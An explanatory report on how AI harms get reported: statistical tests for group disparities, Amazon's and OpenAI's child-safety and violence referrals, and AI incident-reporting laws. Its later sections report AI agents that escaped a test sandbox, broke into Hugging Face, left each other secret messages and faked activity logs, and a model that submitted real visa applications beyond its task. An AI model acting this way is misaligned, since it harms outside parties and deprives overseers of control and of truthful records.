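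A developer will want to check the data after every report, but ordinary statistical tests assume a single look. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has about a 19% chance if someone looks ten times as the data accumulate. Tracking many kinds of harm at once also makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tracks 200 kinds, a result that would occur by chance in only one week out of 1,100 for any one kind would appear nine or ten times a year across all of them.

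One of their solutions treats the test as a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to gain if the starting hypothesis is true. For the group with 10% of users and β = 2, one possible stake multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4 when a report comes from the group and by 0.9 when it doesn't. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.

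In a game like this, the chance of ever turning $1 into $N is at most 1/N, however long the gambler plays, so the analyst can check as often as they like. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 29 groups to 10%, they divide the 10% among the groups and raise an alarm for a group only when its gambler reaches $290. If the group actually sends 40% of the reports, that takes about 80 reports at this stake. Dai and colleagues' version adjusts the stake as reports come in.

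They first tried it on reports of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They compared 29 groups by age and sex, using reports from VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine side effects. When they replayed the reports in order with β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Published studies confirmed only later that young men were the worst affected.

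This is impressive, but Dai and colleagues had the benefit of hindsight. They knew to look for myocarditis, whereas in early 2021 someone would first have had to notice the initial case studies. They also had to multiply separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated.

Their second data set covers about 183,000 people whom three large American lenders refused a mortgage in 2019. An earlier investigation had found racial disparities among applicants whose debts were low relative to their income. Nobody had filed harm reports, so Dai and colleagues simulated them under three assumptions about who complains. They compared 115 groups by race, sex and age, and shuffled the reports 100 times. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test's first alarm:

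| Who reports most | β = 1.2 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425 (one trial never raised an alarm) |
| Everyone refused, equally | 519 | 9,977 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 4,629 |

At β = 1.2, the first groups it flagged suffered the harm 1.65 to 1.7 times as often as average. A faster test, whose guarantee holds only approximately, was less reliable. With β = 1.6 and most reports coming from people with poor finances, the faster test raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged complained a lot and had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

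A developer would do best to start with a low β and raise it if an alarm comes quickly, which the method allows without invalidating the statistics. The test finds only groups that fare worse than others, so the developer also needs to watch the overall rate in case the model harms everyone equally.

### Publicity, campaigns and silence

If a news story makes everyone twice as likely to report, the shares stay the same, so the story doesn't distort either method's result. But publicity rarely affects all reporting equally. Suppose a newspaper links the new version to self-harm, and half of the 30 reports come from people who would otherwise have stayed silent. Without the story, the ratio would have been about 3. Those 15 extra reports may be true, but they make the comparison unfair because users of the older versions read no such story about theirs.

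Unrelated complaints can hide a problem. If a price rise brings in 3,000 reports about the new version, the 30 self-harm reports become 0.75% of its total and the ratio falls to 1.5, below the usual screening threshold. A developer should exclude complaints about prices and outages from the comparison. It can also account for part of a surge by sorting reports by the date of the harm, because a rise in harms that predate the story is harder to attribute to changes in behaviour after it. This check isn't conclusive, because the story will also prompt people to report old cases.

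Organised campaigns of invented reports are a more serious weakness. If the new version had only five genuine self-harm reports among 1,000, its ratio would be 1, but 26 invented reports would raise it to 6. The betting test would be no safer, since 17 invented reports in a row would take the gambler in the example past $290. The test's guarantee limits false alarms from chance, and it holds only if one report doesn't cause the next.

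The developer can count only one report per conversation and check its logs to confirm that the conversation took place. It shouldn't discard reports just because they arrive together, because a parents' group that asks its members to write in may provide the first good evidence of a real fault. Reviewers could check a random sample of the reports that arrived together and calculate the ratio with and without the rest of them.

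Groups that rarely report are the hardest case because the test can miss the harm they suffer. If older users suffer twice as much harm as average but report it half as readily, their share of reports equals their share of users, and the test never flags them. The assumption about *b* protects only against over-reporting, and the reports themselves don't show how much a group under-reports.

The test is also slow to detect small groups. A group that makes up 1% of users and sends 4% of reports has the same fourfold excess as the group in the betting example, but detecting it takes about 700 reports even at the most favourable stake. The test can only find groups that someone has recorded. VAERS reports contained no information on race or ethnicity, so Dai and colleagues couldn't look for racial or ethnic differences. A developer that keeps its form short, as it should, will know little about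 the people who report, but it could ask for age as an optional question and take the language from the conversation.

The remedy for missing reports is to look for harms directly. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla had volunteers install a browser extension that recorded YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. Dai and colleagues, in their paper on aggregated reporting, note that the project found the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. A developer can survey random users in each language, or have reviewers read a random sample of conversations, subject to its privacy rules.

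### What only the developer can check

An outside database that noticed the ratio of 6 could publish a warning and ask questions. The developer could settle most of them within days:

1. Find the 30 conversations in the logs, remove repeats and confirm which version produced each one.
2. Count how many conversations about self-harm each version handled, which gives a proper denominator.
3. Draw a random sample of those conversations from each version, including ones nobody reported, and have reviewers judge the answers without knowing the version.
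4. Compare the results with the dates of updates, and withdraw an update that seems responsible.

The third step matters most because it doesn't depend on who complains. If the older versions answer badly in 2% of these conversations and the new one in 4%, reviewing about 1,100 conversations from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the 30 reports describe serious harm, the developer can restrict the new version while reviewers read the conversations.

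Usage data can also reveal problems that nobody has thought to report. Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations by topic and has a language model label the groups. The labels show what people use Claude for but not whether anyone was harmed, so Dai and colleagues regard this method as a complement to reports. They also warn that a developer left to do this work alone can define the problem narrowly or ignore the result. After Mozilla's study, YouTube responded in public but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations.

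A developer should therefore share enough for outsiders to repeat the calculation. Each month it could publish the number of reports by version and type of harm, the dates of significant updates, the results of its random samples, and the warning signs it investigated, with its reasons for closing each one. It should combine very small groups so nobody can identify a person from the figures.

To compare reporting rates using the 30 and 50 reports, an outsider only needs to know how much the new version was used relative to the others, for example that it handled half as many conversations about self-harm. Developers who object that absolute usage figures for each version would help competitors don't need to publish them for this purpose.

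## Referral to police and child-protection bodies

An AI developer can't search a house or take a child out of danger, so it has to refer such cases to the police or to an organisation that works with them. Companies have recently failed at this in opposite ways. In 2025 Amazon sent the American child-abuse tipline more than a million reports that investigators couldn't use. The same year, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence but didn't tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada.

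### Amazon's million reports

American companies that become aware of suspected sexual abuse images of children, online enticement or child sex trafficking must report them to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs it and makes the reports available to police in the United States and abroad. In 2025 it received 21.3 million reports. Over 1.5 million had some link to generative AI, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), and 1.1 million of those came from Amazon AI Services and contained nothing police could act on.

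Amazon's reports were about data from the public web, not about its customers. The company had scanned billions of items before training its models, and its software flagged 1,098,047 as possible abuse images. Amazon removed them all from the training data and reported them. According to Techdirt, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that Amazon had deliberately set the scanner to flag too much so that it wouldn't miss anything. The reports didn't include the files, their hashes (fingerprints for matching copies), or where Amazon had found them.

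Human reviewers later checked the flagged items. Amazon concluded that 99.60% were false alarms and confirmed 4,376 as abuse images. The scanner rarely flagged harmless items, with an error rate of at most about one in 1,800, since "billions" means at least two billion. But real abuse images were so rare in the data that it still raised about 250 false alarms for each one it found.

Amazon already had a better procedure in its photo-storage service, where people check each match before the company reports it. In 2025 it reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts this way. Amazon has since retracted the 1,093,671 false reports and given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images. It also says it has improved its detection and will include usable information where it can. NCMEC confirms that Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026 but gives no figures.

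### The headlines

NCMEC counted 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. About 380,000 of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, and none of those concerned AI-made images. The New York Times ran the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet", and the press release for a Senate bill cited the article.

NCMEC's reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI". A company might tick it for a newly generated image, for a prompt that asked for one, or for an old photograph in its training data. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, wrote to NCMEC that the form had to change, and NCMEC replied that it was working on an update.

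When Bloomberg explained the mistake in early 2026, Amazon's reports seemed to be matches with known images of real victims, and Pfefferkorn's letter described them that way. Amazon's later review implies that this account was also wrong, and that most of the reported material showed no abuse.

Excluding Amazon's, AI-related reports still rose about sixfold in a year, from 67,000 to roughly 400,000, although some of the increase may come from companies looking harder. More than 182,000 of these reports concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. In another 133,000, the company gave too little information for NCMEC to tell how anyone had used AI.

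Companies also fail to label images that AI made. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that companies marked about 11,000 files as AI-generated from 2023 to 2025, while NCMEC's own staff identified 158,000. Investigators need that label when they have to find out whether a child in a picture is real.

### Why police can't sort the reports

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a 2024 paper by Pfefferkorn and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory, draws on interviews with police, platform staff and staff at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Police officers said they received far more reports than they could investigate and couldn't tell which ones mattered most. For example, two reports may each describe a man who uploaded one image. One man could be collecting old pictures and the other abusing a child in his home, but officers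 couldn't tell which was which from the reports.

The Stanford group found that companies made this worse by leaving fields empty and by not marking which of the reported images people had shared as a joke or in outrage. Some companies also didn't record whether an employee had looked at the file. Without that record, NCMEC may not be allowed to open the file, and the police may need a warrant to do so.

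NCMEC's software now recognises files that its staff have already labelled, which helps because only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. Police can now sort their queues with a case-management tool. In 2025 NCMEC identified more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

Other problems persist. More than 10% of companies' reports in 2025 didn't contain enough information to establish where the offence took place, so NCMEC couldn't send them to a particular police force. It names 12 companies for which this was true of over half their reports. Four of them are Amazon AI Services, the chatbot company Character Technologies, the image-generation company Invoke AI and Elon Musk's X.AI, so AI businesses are well represented. (NCMEC says X.AI has also improved in 2026.)

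The 2024 REPORT Act required companies to report enticement and trafficking as well. Their trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC regards the new number as a more realistic picture of the crime. It may well be, but it also means more cases to investigate.

### Crying wolf

Banks had this problem earlier, because they have to report transactions that might be money laundering and regulators fine them if they miss some. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), the economist Előd Takáts modelled what happens when the fines go up. In his model, a bank sees uncertain signs of crime and can pass on only a brief report. The government may later discover that a transaction was criminal, but it can't check how suspicious it looked to the bank at the time. A moderate fine makes the bank watch more carefully. A very large fine makes it report transactions it hardly suspects,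 and in the extreme case it reports everything, which helps investigators no more than reporting nothing.

The reason is easy to see in a simplified version. Suppose a company thinks a case has probability *p* of being a real crime. A report costs it *c*, and failing to report a real crime costs it a penalty *F*. It will report whenever:

pF > c, or p > c/F

If a report costs $10 and the penalty for failing to report a real case is $1 million, the company reports anything with more than a one in 100,000 chance of being real.

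Now suppose the company has 1,000 cases. Ten have a 50% chance of being real, and the other 990 have a 0.1% chance. If the company reports only the ten, police investigate all ten and find about five crimes. If it reports all 1,000 without distinguishing them, the reports include about one more crime, but police who have time for only 100 cases find 0.6 crimes on average.

Takáts proposed smaller fines and a fee for each report. In the simplified version, a fee *f* raises the threshold to (c + f)/F, so a fee of about $10,000 would stop the company from reporting cases with less than a 1% chance of being real. He found that American bank data were consistent with the model, since reports had increased while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This evidence is only suggestive, because prosecutions can fall for other reasons.

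A flat fee for reports would be a mistake in child protection. American law requires companies to report abuse images they know about but doesn't require them to search, so a company could avoid the fee by not looking. A quality rule is better. NCMEC could refuse any bulk submission that contains no file, hash or location, and regulators could fine companies that keep sending such reports after a warning. Companies would not be fined for honest mistakes. Under this rule, Amazon would have discovered its problem within days of its first batch, and a few people checking a sample of the flags would have found the cause.

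Amazon's behaviour fits the model, since it chose to over-report for fear of missing something. It is unclear whether Amazon feared the fine or the publicity, but the model's prediction is the same either way.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user who went on to carry out a school shooting on 10 February 2026. A human reviewer considered both a ban and a referral to the police, and the company banned her but did not refer her. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning". *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (AM 920 The Answer) reports that OpenAI's threshold for a referral at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm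 to others.

OpenAI staff disagreed about the case at the time (TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026)). British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Seven families allege that the company feared setting a precedent that would oblige it to call the police about every user planning violence, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, OpenAI detected and triaged the case correctly but failed to escalate it to the police.

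The word "imminent" may be a large part of the problem. An attack eight months away isn't imminent in any ordinary sense, so a reviewer could have applied the rule correctly and still reached this result. The rule suits an immediate threat, such as a man with a gun outside a flat, but works badly when someone is slowly becoming dangerous, which is when police or doctors have the most time to help.

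The ban stopped the attacker from using that account, but it also meant OpenAI could no longer see what she would have written there. She had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company found it only after her name became public.

O'Leary's letter and OpenAI's later account of its procedures describe these changes:

| | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for referral | Imminent and credible risk to others | The same, but the user need not mention a target, a means or a time |
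| Hard cases | Human reviewers | Mental health and behavioural experts also advise |
| Canadian police | Contacted after the attack | Direct points of contact, promised in February |
| Banned users who return | The system missed the second account | Stronger detection, promised in February |

O'Leary writes that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. That is a significant admission, though an easy one to make once the outcome is known. We can't tell how many other accounts looked just as worrying in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

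O'Leary writes in late February that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", which would put at least part of the change before the attack. If so, nobody seems to have gone back to the accounts that reviewers had considered referring under the old rule. A developer that lowers its threshold should reread those cases first. There can't be many compared with the daily flow of new flags, and they are the most likely to include a case the old rule got wrong.

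It also remains hard to see how a reviewer can judge that violence is imminent when the user has given no hint of timing. It would be clearer to drop the word "imminent" and have reviewers assess how likely and how serious the harm is. Urgency could then determine how quickly the police are told.

OpenAI's referral rules concern harm to others. Under its 2025 policy, the company handled conversations about suicide and self-harm separately, by directing people to sources of help, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

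### Lawsuits and a Canadian bill

There were 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman by the time 30 more plaintiffs joined the victims' litigation (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia filed its own suit in September 2026, asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. In December, a California judge ordered the release of the attacker's ChatGPT conversations (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

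OpenAI moved to dismiss the lawsuits on 7 December. It argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It also says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These numbers suggest that the model often behaved as intended, but so many refusals to one person are also a warning sign, and software can easily count them.

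The comparison with a therapist gives only limited support to either side. A therapist has met the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while OpenAI has more than a billion users and mostly relies on what they type. But unlike a therapist, OpenAI can search months of a person's messages in seconds.

Canada's parliament is considering *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would create a Digital Safety Commission. The commission would have to publish guidelines on when and how a chatbot company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and what information it should provide. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the danger needn't be imminent. The bill wouldn't require companies to notify the police or to search conversations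 for harmful content. It would require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm anyone, and to direct them to a crisis service staffed by people.

Companies would also have to disclose their criteria for notifying police and the number of notifications they made. This is useful, but the public would also need to know how many cases reviewers considered and decided not to refer, and how many referrals the police found credible.

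The bill was still before a committee in early December. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, pointed out to the committee how much the bill leaves to later regulation. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times objects that unclear duties backed by penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies towards caution at users' expense. The piece comes from an advocacy group, but Takáts's model supports the concern. If courts or regulators punish AI developers for staying silent and nobody punishes them for referring too much, police could end up with a violence tipline as overloaded as the one for child abuse.

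### A rare crime among a billion users

Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is planning serious violence, though nobody knows the true rate. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be excellent for software that reads conversations.

| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,200 | About 1.2 billion |
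| Flagged | 1,188 | About 1.2 million |
| Not flagged | 12 | Nearly everyone |

Only about one flag in 1,000 is right. Before a flag, the odds that a given user is planning violence are one to a million. The detector flags 99% of planners and 0.1% of everyone else, so a planner is 990 times as likely to be flagged. A flag therefore raises the odds to about one to 1,000, which means the flagged person is still almost certainly not planning violence.

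A more sensitive detector wouldn't help much. Catching every planner would add 12 correct flags and remove none of the 1.2 million false ones. Reducing false flags would help far more. If the detector wrongly flagged one person in 100,000, 9% of its flags would be right. For half to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one person in a million.

OpenAI made 200-odd police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, far below the volume in this example. Its software must flag far fewer people, or its staff must reject nearly all of the flags.

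### What human review can repair

Reading 1.2 million conversations at ten minutes each takes 200,000 hours. That would require 5,000 full-time reviewers if that many conversations were flagged every week, or about 100 if they were flagged over a year.

Suppose a first reviewer passes on 90% of the real planners and 1% of the others. A specialist team then looks at each remaining case with more context and refers 90% of the real planners and 5% of the others:

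| After | Real planners | Other people | Share who are planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1,188 | 1,200,000 | 0.1% |
| First reviewer | 1,069 | 12,000 | 8% |
| Specialist team | 962 | 600 | 62% |

In this example, two rounds of human review turn a useless list into one that police could take seriously, but the reviewers also dismiss 226 real planners whom the software had flagged. That is nearly 19 times as many as the software misses. The Tumbler Ridge case was also a miss at the human review stage.

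The table is optimistic because it assumes that the errors in each round of review are independent. If a novelist's realistic draft of a murderer's diary fools the first reviewer, it will probably also fool a specialist who reads the same pages. A second review is much more useful if the specialist has new information. It might show that the user asked for help with chapter headings last week, or that he has returned after a ban and typed in a real person's address.

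The developer's logs lack some of the most important facts, such as whether a user who describes a violent plan owns a gun or whether his former wife has already called the police about him. The police may know both, which is a reason to refer some cases the developer is still unsure about. But even the police can't know what he will do. Many people who describe violent plans never carry them out, and someone who is serious may tell the chatbot very little.

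### Privacy, police visits and people who stop asking for help

Reading flagged conversations intrudes on people's privacy even when nobody calls the police. In the example, staff read the private conversations of 1.2 million people who have done nothing wrong. A developer can reduce this intrusion by showing the first reviewer only the flagged passage and the text around it, and opening the rest of the account only if that passage looks serious.

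Wrongful referrals harm the people reported. In 2021 Google reported a San Francisco father who had photographed his sick toddler for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, according to Kashmir Hill's 2022 article in The New York Times. A police visit about suspected violence could go much worse, because officers may arrive armed and expecting an attack. A malicious person could also borrow someone's phone and type threats into a chatbot to get the police sent to the owner's home.

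Suppose, as a guess, that 5% of the planners would go on to kill one person each, and that a police visit would stop half of them. Referring everyone who gets past the first reviewer would then save about 27 lives but cause 12,000 wrongful visits, or about 450 for each life saved. Waiting for the specialists would save 24 lives and cause 600 wrongful visits, or 25 for each life saved. The specialist round would therefore spare 11,400 people a wrongful visit, but about three more people would be killed.

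Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what a police visit involves. If a local officer usually just talks to the person for ten minutes, it probably isn't, and the developer should refer more cases. If visits often lead to drawn guns or a night in a cell, the specialist round looks much better. The police response matters as much as the developer's threshold, so the developer and the police should agree on the response before setting the threshold.

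The calculation leaves out people who stop asking for help. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before anyone else, but if he believes it will call the police, he may tell nobody. People thinking about suicide may also stay silent, even if the company doesn't refer such cases, because few users know the details of its policy. They are a much larger group than people planning attacks. OpenAI estimated that they make up 0.15% of weekly users, which would now be 1.8 million people. If fear of the police kept even a small fraction of them from getting help, the resulting deaths could outnumber those that referrals prevent. There is no good evidence on how many would stay away, or on how much talking to a chatbot helps them. A developer could at least survey its users before and after publicising a new referral policy.

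On balance, a developer should report credible threats against other people to the police even without a date or a named target, but only after specialists have reviewed them. It should not wait until an attack seems more likely than not, because a one in five chance of a school shooting is enough reason to contact the police. If a case falls below the threshold for referral, the developer should do more than ban the user. It can set a date to review the case again and watch for new accounts from the same person. OpenAI has also announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, who could hear about a worrying conversation before the police do.

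The specialist team needs the authority to refer a case itself, so that the decision doesn't depend on whether an executive fears setting a precedent. Anyone who overrules the team should have to put the reasons in writing.

### What a usable referral contains

NCMEC counts a report as a "referral" if it gives police enough to work with, which usually means details of the user, the images and a possible location. If it gives too little, or the image has gone viral and many people have already reported it, NCMEC calls it "informational". In 2025 it put more than 4.5 million reports in that second category. A threat of violence needs similar basics and some extra context. Suppose a man in Ohio has told a chatbot that he will shoot his former manager:

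| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Urgency | Possible attack on Friday. Please assess today. |
| Person | Name on the account (unverified), email address, phone number |
| Place | His internet connection points to Dayton. He names a warehouse there. |
| Words | Six messages in full, with times, time zone and the chatbot's replies |
| Target and means | Names the manager. Says he owns a rifle (unconfirmed). |
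| Reasons for doubt | He wrote crime stories on the same account in March. |
| Checks so far | Software flagged the account. Two employees read the six messages. |
| History | One earlier ban for threats, on another account |
| Contact | A named employee who answers day and night, and a case number |

A nervous company is most likely to leave out the reasons for doubt, but officers need them to decide whether to send a patrol car or an armed team. The referral should also separate what the user wrote from what the company infers, because "he said he owns a rifle" can easily become "he is armed" as it passes from one person to the next.

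The six messages are enough to start with. The developer should preserve the rest of the account so that nobody can delete it, but shouldn't hand over years of unrelated conversations. If the police want more, they can usually ask a court.

A developer with users in nearly every country needs to know which police force to contact, and how, before an emergency. Canada, for example, asked OpenAI for a direct point of contact. For child abuse, NCMEC finds the right police force for every company. No clearing house handles threats of violence on that scale, so each developer has to build its own list of police contacts.

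The police should report back on whether the threat was credible and what they did. After a few hundred referrals, the developer could replace the invented percentages in the tables above with measured ones. The measured percentages would cover only referred cases, so outside specialists would also need to reread a random sample of the cases the developer decided not to refer.

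## Reports to governments and other developers

Reports to governments and other developers concern faults in the AI system itself, whereas police referrals concern people who may do harm. A developer may have to tell a government about a fault, and may need to warn other developers whose models share it. Most harm reports lead to neither. The developer has a legal duty to report only if the facts fit a definition in a law, and the definitions differ so much that a death may be reportable in the EU but not in California.

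### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires two groups of AI providers to report serious incidents. Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must report to national authorities, though the EU has moved to postpone its high-risk rules. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine the two sets of reports or publish them.

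An incident is "serious" if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Sidhu and colleagues note that this definition excludes near misses. Article 73 allows two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten to report a death and 15 to report other serious incidents. Article 55 does not specify a number of days, but according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a voluntary code of practice does, and its deadlines also vary with severity. The code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

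The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is much narrower. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. Roughly, this means that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
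- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to draw out this behaviour don't count.

New York's RAISE Act, in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same list.

| | EU, Article 55 and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
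|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect confidential information | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests |
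| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

Both states also require developers to notify the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue. A smaller company that trains a large enough model must also report, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

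New York is still setting up its system under the RAISE Act. Its office opened a registration portal in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that, apart from the EU, California and New York, "no other jurisdiction" mandated AI-specific incident reporting. That list is incomplete. Illinois has enacted a similar law that starts in 2027, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government since 2023, as Wei and Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), though whether illegal content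 is an "incident" is debatable.

Few of the harms in earlier sections would be reported to an American state under these laws. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, so even if ChatGPT had contributed, the shooting would fall far short of California's threshold of 50. Members of the public can send reports to California or New York, but a mother's report about her son's delusion would lead to no action. The form has to include a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and officials don't have to review the answer.

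### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and confined the agents to a computing environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online and then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test and without being told to.

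At a hearing on 10 August, a senior official in California's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth has several conditions, and Arnold and Llerena go through them:

1. **Deception to get around controls.** This was arguable in July, when the public didn't know whether the agents had hidden what they were doing.
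2. **No test designed to draw out this behaviour.** This condition was probably met. OpenAI was testing hacking skills on set tasks and doesn't seem to have planned for an attack on a real company.
3. **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to show, because a break-in with no injuries and limited losses is a long way from mass casualties.

The case for the first condition soon looked stronger. In late August, outside investigators reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. By then the official had already given California's answer. A developer has only 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, but may need longer to establish the facts that decide whether a report is required. Arnold and Llerena object that a law shouldn't require a company to have this information before reporting, because reporting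 is supposed to produce it.

The agency told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reading, and the limit makes sense for incidents like the theft of a developer's payroll files, but it is a poor reason to leave out a case where the developer's own models carried out the attack.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That doesn't mean EU law required it to, since a company can also give notice out of caution. But it is much easier to tell whether notice is required under a regime with a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches than under one whose criteria are deception and catastrophe.

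Even a mandatory report to California might have added little. The state's form must collect the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena want to know how hard it was to escape the closed environment, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there were earlier warnings. On the last point, Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May.

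### The federal definition

The US government began its own process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted the applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

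*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the US government's response. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

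In those practices, a "control incident" happens when an agent does something serious that nobody told it to do, and this undermines the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An attack in which an outsider hijacks the agent with planted instructions belongs in a different category. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

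The Hugging Face break-in clearly fits this definition, and the visa applications seem to as well. But the practices that come with the definition are voluntary, and the state laws that carry fines probably don't cover these events. The two could be linked, because California and New York may each let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's reporting rules, if its standards are equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of each report. California's law doesn't require copies, so the state could end up with less information than before if a developer followed the federal standards.

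### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, and identified seven choices that anyone designing such a system has to make. The last column applies them to California and New York:

| Choice | Options | The two state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone responsible | Some of both |
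| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims; regulators or others | Developers to a state office; the public may |
| Type of incident | Safety, security, rights | Mainly safety |
| How far events went | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss, harm | Almost only harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential |
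| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit, penalties | Official review and yearly anonymised totals |

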